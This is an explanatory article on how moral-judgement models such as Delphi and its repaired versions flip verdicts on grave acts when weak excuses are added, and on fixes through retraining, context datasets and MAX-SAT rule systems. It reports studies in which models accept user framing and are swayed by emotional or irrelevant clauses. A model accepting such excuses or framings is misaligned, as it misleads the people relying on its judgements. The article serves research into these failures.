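| Pairs tested | Flips wanted | Before | Only the five excuses lose weight | A gap in the data closes | The model ignores clauses |
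|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New grave act, trained excuse | 0% | 40% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| New grave act, new excuse | 0% | 40% | 38% | 8% | 5% |
| Minor act that a trained excuse justifies | 100% | 90% | 35% | 88% | 30% |

The top row is the same in all three cases, so testing only the trained excuses cannot distinguish them. A classifier that follows surface cues may still accept a sixth excuse, while one that only lacked data should reject it. If a classifier gives hunger the same weight for every act, retraining could also stop it from excusing a hungry person who takes bread. Without tests on minor acts, the last column would look like a complete success.

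Retraining might help only with excuses that resemble the trained ones. Both views could explain that result, since filling a large gap in the data may take more than a few hundred phrases.

### What the failed queries taught Delphi+

For Delphi+, the retrained version of Delphi, Jiang and colleagues selected 78,131 queries that the public had typed into the demo. About 59,000 concerned social identities such as gender, race, religion or nationality. Others were about trade-offs that the Norm Bank rarely covered, such as "mass genocide for greater good". At least three crowdworkers reviewed Delphi's answer to each query and corrected it if they thought it was wrong. The group then trained the new model on the Norm Bank and about 200,000 additional labelled items.

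The genocide query combines a terrible act with a respectable purpose. A classifier needs phrases like this to learn that the weight of a reason depends on the act, but the group's account doesn't include the number of queries with such trade-offs.

The published test of Delphi+ instead measures social bias. The researchers combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social identities to produce 8,094 sentences, such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted every disagreement with a sentence as a sign of bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the sentences (about 105) and Delphi+ with 0.7% (about 57).

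The new examples roughly halved the errors. Adding the word "should", as in "poor people should have the right to own property", had a larger effect without any retraining. It reduced the original Delphi's disagreement from 1.3% to 0.2%, and Delphi+'s to 0.1%. Many of the original Delphi's errors may therefore have come from treating the sentences as claims about how the world is, since poor people often lack these rights in practice.

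None of these sentences offers an excuse for a wrong act, so we can't tell from this result whether a clause about hunger or jobs would change Delphi+'s verdicts. The original Delphi paper describes this work under the heading "Fortifying Delphi against Social Biases", which fairly describes what the group measured. The group reported its 259-item test of added context only for the original Delphi. There seems to be no published flip rate for Delphi+ on weak excuses for grave acts.

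The human-rights result shows that new examples can help with new sentences on the same topic, which is some evidence that Delphi lacked data. But the test and most of the added queries were about identities, so it is less clear whether a few labelled genocide queries would help with arson or kidnapping.

Someone could test whether new examples stop the flips by giving Delphi and Delphi+ the same minimal pairs. The pairs would have to exclude phrases from the 78,131 queries added to Delphi+'s training data, which probably include many of the viral ones. Otherwise, Delphi+ might condemn genocide "if it makes everyone happy" only because it had learned the correct answer to that phrase.

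More ordinary training data would probably help less. In Jiang and colleagues' tests with a smaller model, using all of the training data instead of 0.1% raised accuracy from 86.9% to 93.2%. A thousand times as many examples removed only about half of the errors, and these were errors on typical items, not on rare combinations of grave acts and weak excuses.

### Training on contexts that change a verdict

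The Norm Bank's templates often added context without changing the label. A model might learn more about reasons from a dataset in which the context does make a difference. *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* (Rao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a large dataset of this kind. For an everyday act such as setting a fire, it lists contexts that make the act more acceptable ("at a BBQ") or less acceptable ("to get revenge"), with an explanation for each. For example, setting a fire in a field of dry grass is worse because the fire is likely to get out of control.

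GPT-3 wrote the first 212,000 contexts. A critic model, trained to imitate people's ratings of such contexts, rejected more than half of them. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the remaining 85,000, had it write new contexts, filtered these too, and repeated the process. A second filter removed contexts that only reworded others. The final dataset has 578,000 contexts for 115,000 acts. People judged 85.9% of a sample to be valid, which suggests that about 80,000 are faulty.

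The researchers then tested the final model on 6,000 acts that it had not trained on. People accepted 71% of its contexts, compared with 56% of GPT-3's. The critic accepted 86%, compared with 77% of GPT-4's, but this comparison favours the new model because the critic had chosen the data it trained on. The improvement over GPT-3 carried over to new acts, though these were from the same collection of everyday situations as the training acts.

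However, the model generates contexts, not verdicts. It might correctly offer a barbecue as a context that makes a fire more acceptable and still be unable to judge whether hunger excuses a murder. Developers could train a classifier on the dataset, but the dataset has two gaps that matter for the hunger case.

Every context in the dataset is supposed to make the act better or worse. A classifier trained only on these examples would have no examples of irrelevant clauses and might learn that every clause counts. The trained model sometimes made this mistake, such as when it gave "while in a relationship" as a context that affects whether staying up all night is acceptable. The labels also give only the direction of the effect, so they don't distinguish a reason that changes the verdict from one that is too weak to do so.

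The dataset also leaves out extreme acts. Rao and colleagues note that there may be no reasonable context that would justify genocide, and they leave identifying such acts to future work. That is sensible for a study of everyday norms, but a classifier would need those cases to learn when to keep its verdict. Someone extending the dataset could add grave acts with attractive excuses and label the excuses as insufficient.

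Training data can also include counterfactual edits, which are small changes to a case that reverse the correct verdict. The paired scenarios in ETHICS are similar to these. But nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains a moral classifier on one kind of edit and then measures its flip rate on justifying, outweighed and irrelevant clauses.

### Steadier about order, but not about framing

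The closest substitute is *Consistency Is Not Validity*, in which training a model on moral arguments more than halved the number of verdicts that flipped when the options swapped places. The training used 156 dilemmas from four classic books. A solver, a program that checks logical conditions, had confirmed that in each dilemma a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both. The model wrote arguments about a dilemma eight at a time, then compared them in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, neither argument won, so an argument could not gain from its position.

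The improvement carried over to dilemmas from a different source, but not to other kinds of change. The trained model became more likely to accept a user's framing. On a set of 709 classical fables paired with altered versions, its accuracy at identifying the moral fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. It also judged arguments less consistently. In a separate collection of argument pairs, reversing the order changed its preference for 38.5% of pairs, up from about 30% before training.

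The researchers also tried putting four worked examples in the untrained model's prompt. With examples chosen for the purpose, order flips fell from 14.3% to 2.1%, a lower rate than training achieved. But the model accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts, up from 5.2%, and called 32 of 587 clear-cut scenarios impossible to resolve, up from 5.

A developer who reported only the order flips would have claimed success in both cases. But a model that has learned to disregard one irrelevant feature may not disregard others. The results don't show whether surface cues or missing data cause the flips, because the training included no examples of misleading framing. If missing data is the cause, we would not expect training on the order of options to teach the model to disregard framing.

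### Adding rules to Delphi

DelphiHybrid, the other repair, combines Delphi's verdicts with explicit rules. Jiang and colleagues wanted it to handle queries like "performing genocide if it creates jobs", where a person would weigh the jobs against the harm, and to let people inspect each step.

The system first has GPT-3 reword the phrase, and discards versions that change the meaning. It also splits the phrase at words such as "if", "because" and "for", which here would separate the genocide from the jobs. Delphi then judges the original, the reworded versions and the parts.

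Next, the system applies ten principles based on the moral philosopher Bernard Gert's work, such as "do not kill" and "do not cause pain". It finds the relevant principles with COMET, a model trained on 1.33 million pieces of common-sense knowledge. Given "shooting a bear to save your child", COMET predicts that the person needed a gun and that a bear dies. The system counts morally important words in such predictions, and hand-written rules turn the counts into verdicts. For instance, if the count for protecting someone is higher than the count for killing, a rule returns a neutral verdict, because saving a life may justify the killing.

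By this stage, the system has many judgements, and some contradict each other. It links the conflicting pairs and treats the choice between them as a *maximum satisfiability* (MAX-SAT) problem. When no solution can satisfy every condition, a MAX-SAT solver looks for the one that satisfies the most, giving important conditions more weight. *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (2026) distinguishes hard constraints, which any solution must satisfy, from soft ones, which the solver satisfies as far as it can. In DelphiHybrid, all the moral judgements are soft, so the solver can reject even "do not kill" if the judgements that conflict with it carry more weight.

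For each judgement i, let xᵢ be 1 if the system keeps it and 0 if it drops it, and let wᵢ be its weight. For each conflicting pair, let xᵢⱼ be 0 if the system keeps both judgements and 1 otherwise. The solver maximises Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ. Dropping a judgement therefore lowers this total by the judgement's weight, and keeping both judgements in a conflicting pair lowers it by one. A majority vote among the remaining judgements then gives the verdict.

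### Genocide and jobs, worked through

The judgements in this example are invented, but the weights are the ones that the group used:

| What is judged | Source | Verdict | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performing genocide if it creates jobs | Delphi | acceptable | 3 |
| Committing genocide to create jobs | Delphi | wrong | 3 |
| Performing genocide | Delphi | wrong | 1 |
| Creating jobs | Delphi | acceptable | 1 |
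| The whole phrase | "Do not kill" | wrong | 1 |
| The genocide alone | "Do not kill" | wrong | 1 |

Suppose Delphi's approval of the original phrase conflicts with each of the four condemnations. Its approval of creating jobs conflicts with nothing, since creating jobs can be good even if genocide is a terrible way to do it. Keeping all six judgements scores 10 for their weights and nothing for the four conflicts. Dropping the approval of the original phrase scores 7 for the remaining weights and 4 for the resolved conflicts, a total of 11. Dropping the four condemnations instead scores 4 + 4 = 8. The highest-scoring option is therefore to drop the approval of the original phrase, which leaves a vote of four to one for "wrong".

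Suppose that Delphi also approves of the rewritten phrase. Each of the two approvals conflicts with each of the three remaining condemnations, which makes six conflicts. Dropping the approvals scores 4 + 6 = 10, but dropping the condemnations scores 7 + 6 = 13, so the system would discard its own rule against killing and return "acceptable". To prevent this with rules alone, it would need at least seven condemnations with a weight of 1, instead of three.

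In this example, then, the repair works only if Delphi gives the right verdict on a different wording. The group's published example, "mass genocide for greater good", is similar. Delphi classified that phrase as neutral, which counts as acceptable, but gave negative verdicts on "mass genocide" alone and on genocide "in order to achieve a greater good" and "in the name of the greater good". The moral rules also supported the negative final verdict, but three of Delphi's five judgements were already negative without them. Taking the majority verdict across several wordings of the question would have corrected this error without any moral rules.

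Giving whole phrases extra weight lets a justifying clause overrule the default verdict on an act. Delphi condemns "shooting a bear" but not "shooting a bear to save your child", and a system that gave the parts more weight might condemn both. But the same weights apply when Delphi wrongly approves of a grave act in every wording, so the rules have to correct the error.

### What the rules gained and cost

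Jiang and colleagues tested DelphiHybrid on morally charged queries from the demo that were difficult for Delphi. Its accuracy on these was 3.7% higher than Delphi's, a gain of at most about four correct answers per hundred queries. On ordinary Norm Bank items, its accuracy was 2.0% lower.

The choice of queries also favoured the new system. If researchers collect cases that are hard for one model, almost any other model will do better on some of them by chance. The test measures accuracy on single queries and doesn't compare each act with and without its excuse, so it can't show how many of the corrected verdicts were flips caused by an added clause.

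If both figures are percentage points, the hybrid makes fewer errors overall only when difficult queries are more than about 35% of the total, because 3.7 × 0.35 roughly equals 2.0 × 0.65. Most users of a moral classifier would ask about difficult cases much less often than that. But some errors are more serious than others, and a developer might accept a few more mistakes about rudeness to avoid approving genocide.

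The rules have another drawback. The group had trained Delphi on examples partly so that scientists would not have to impose their own moral principles, but someone has to choose the principles in DelphiHybrid. Jiang and colleagues say that they do not endorse Gert's theory over others and that developers could substitute a different set, though the developers would still have to choose that set.

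Some of the choices are also hard to notice. The system can apply one principle in several ways, and each application gets its own weight and vote. In the genocide example, "do not kill" appears twice, so it has twice the influence of a principle that appears once. Converting common-sense predictions to counts of important words could also make a rule give the wrong result, for instance if someone asks about killing time or killing the engine.

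Making "do not kill" a hard constraint would stop the solver from discarding it, but a strict version would also condemn killing in self-defence. A narrower rule against killing innocent people would avoid that mistake, but a language model would still have to recognise who was innocent and whether anyone died. The solver cannot correct errors in the facts it receives. The hybrid does let a person find them, because the graph shows which judgements the system kept, which it dropped and which rules produced them.

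A later system, described in *Are You the A-hole?* (2026), uses similar methods to resolve disagreements between people. Language models extract claims from the comments on a dispute, and a solver treats them as weighted testimony, keeping claims about the facts separate from judgements of character. The system overturned the most popular verdict in 62% of 600 disputes that divided the commenters, and its results agreed with an independent human evaluation 86% of the time. This suggests that a solver can do more than count votes, but it doesn't show whether one can reconcile two verdicts on the same act with and without an excuse.

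### Larger models and more reasoning

Newer models might have stopped making such errors without any special fix. In 2022, Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman found that GPT-3 still accepted weak excuses for shoving children into traffic. No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to test weak excuses for grave acts systematically, either across model sizes or with reasoning switched on and off. The available results are about milder cases.

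In the 2025 Delphi paper, which tested models that are now old, GPT-4 did almost no better than GPT-3.5 without examples in the prompt, matching 79.5% of Norm Bank labels compared with 79.4%. Part of the problem was probably that the prompt didn't show how the crowdworkers used the labels. Adding worked examples raised GPT-3's agreement from 60.2% to 82.8%.

*Consistency Is Not Validity*, from October 2026, compares two sizes of Gemma 4 as judges of arguments on everyday topics. When people clearly preferred one of two arguments, reversing their order changed the smaller model's choice 22.7% of the time and the larger model's only 2.6%. But when a model chose the same argument in both orders, the larger one agreed with people only slightly more often than the smaller, 80.4% of the time compared with 78.5%.

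Emotional additions are closer to the hunger clause, since a feeling can make a claim more sympathetic without making it more reasonable. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) added emotions to reasonable and unreasonable claims from the justice section of ETHICS, which covers everyday questions of fairness. Positive emotions substantially raised most models' acceptability ratings for unreasonable claims. Larger models were not always less affected. Anger lowered the average rating by 1.50 points for Qwen-3-8B and by 2.02 for the larger Qwen-3-30B. Remorse barely affected most models' ratings of unreasonable claims but raised GPT-OSS-20B's by 1.70 points.

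Models that change a similar share of labels can still differ in how often they reverse the verdict. In the Reddit study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva (March 2026), surface edits changed 7.3% of GPT-4.1's labels and 7.6% of Qwen2.5-72B's. But across the edits to the content of posts, 28% of GPT-4.1's changes moved the narrator between blamed and cleared, compared with 78% of Qwen's. If these proportions hold for the surface edits, GPT-4.1 reversed its verdict on about 2% of posts and Qwen on about 6%. Part of the difference arises because Qwen rarely used the intermediate labels, so it is not clear that GPT-4.1 understood the posts better.

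There is even less evidence on whether reasoning helps. In 2026, models with extended reasoning did no better than the others in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's smaller test, and reasoning had little effect on five of the six average shifts that Sauter and Schirmer measured. Neither result rules out a benefit for grave acts. Describing the victims first might lead a model to the verdict that no number of jobs could outweigh their deaths, but the model might also produce a fluent defence of whatever verdict the clause favours. To find out which happens more often, a researcher could run the same model with and without reasoning on the series of worsening acts proposed earlier.
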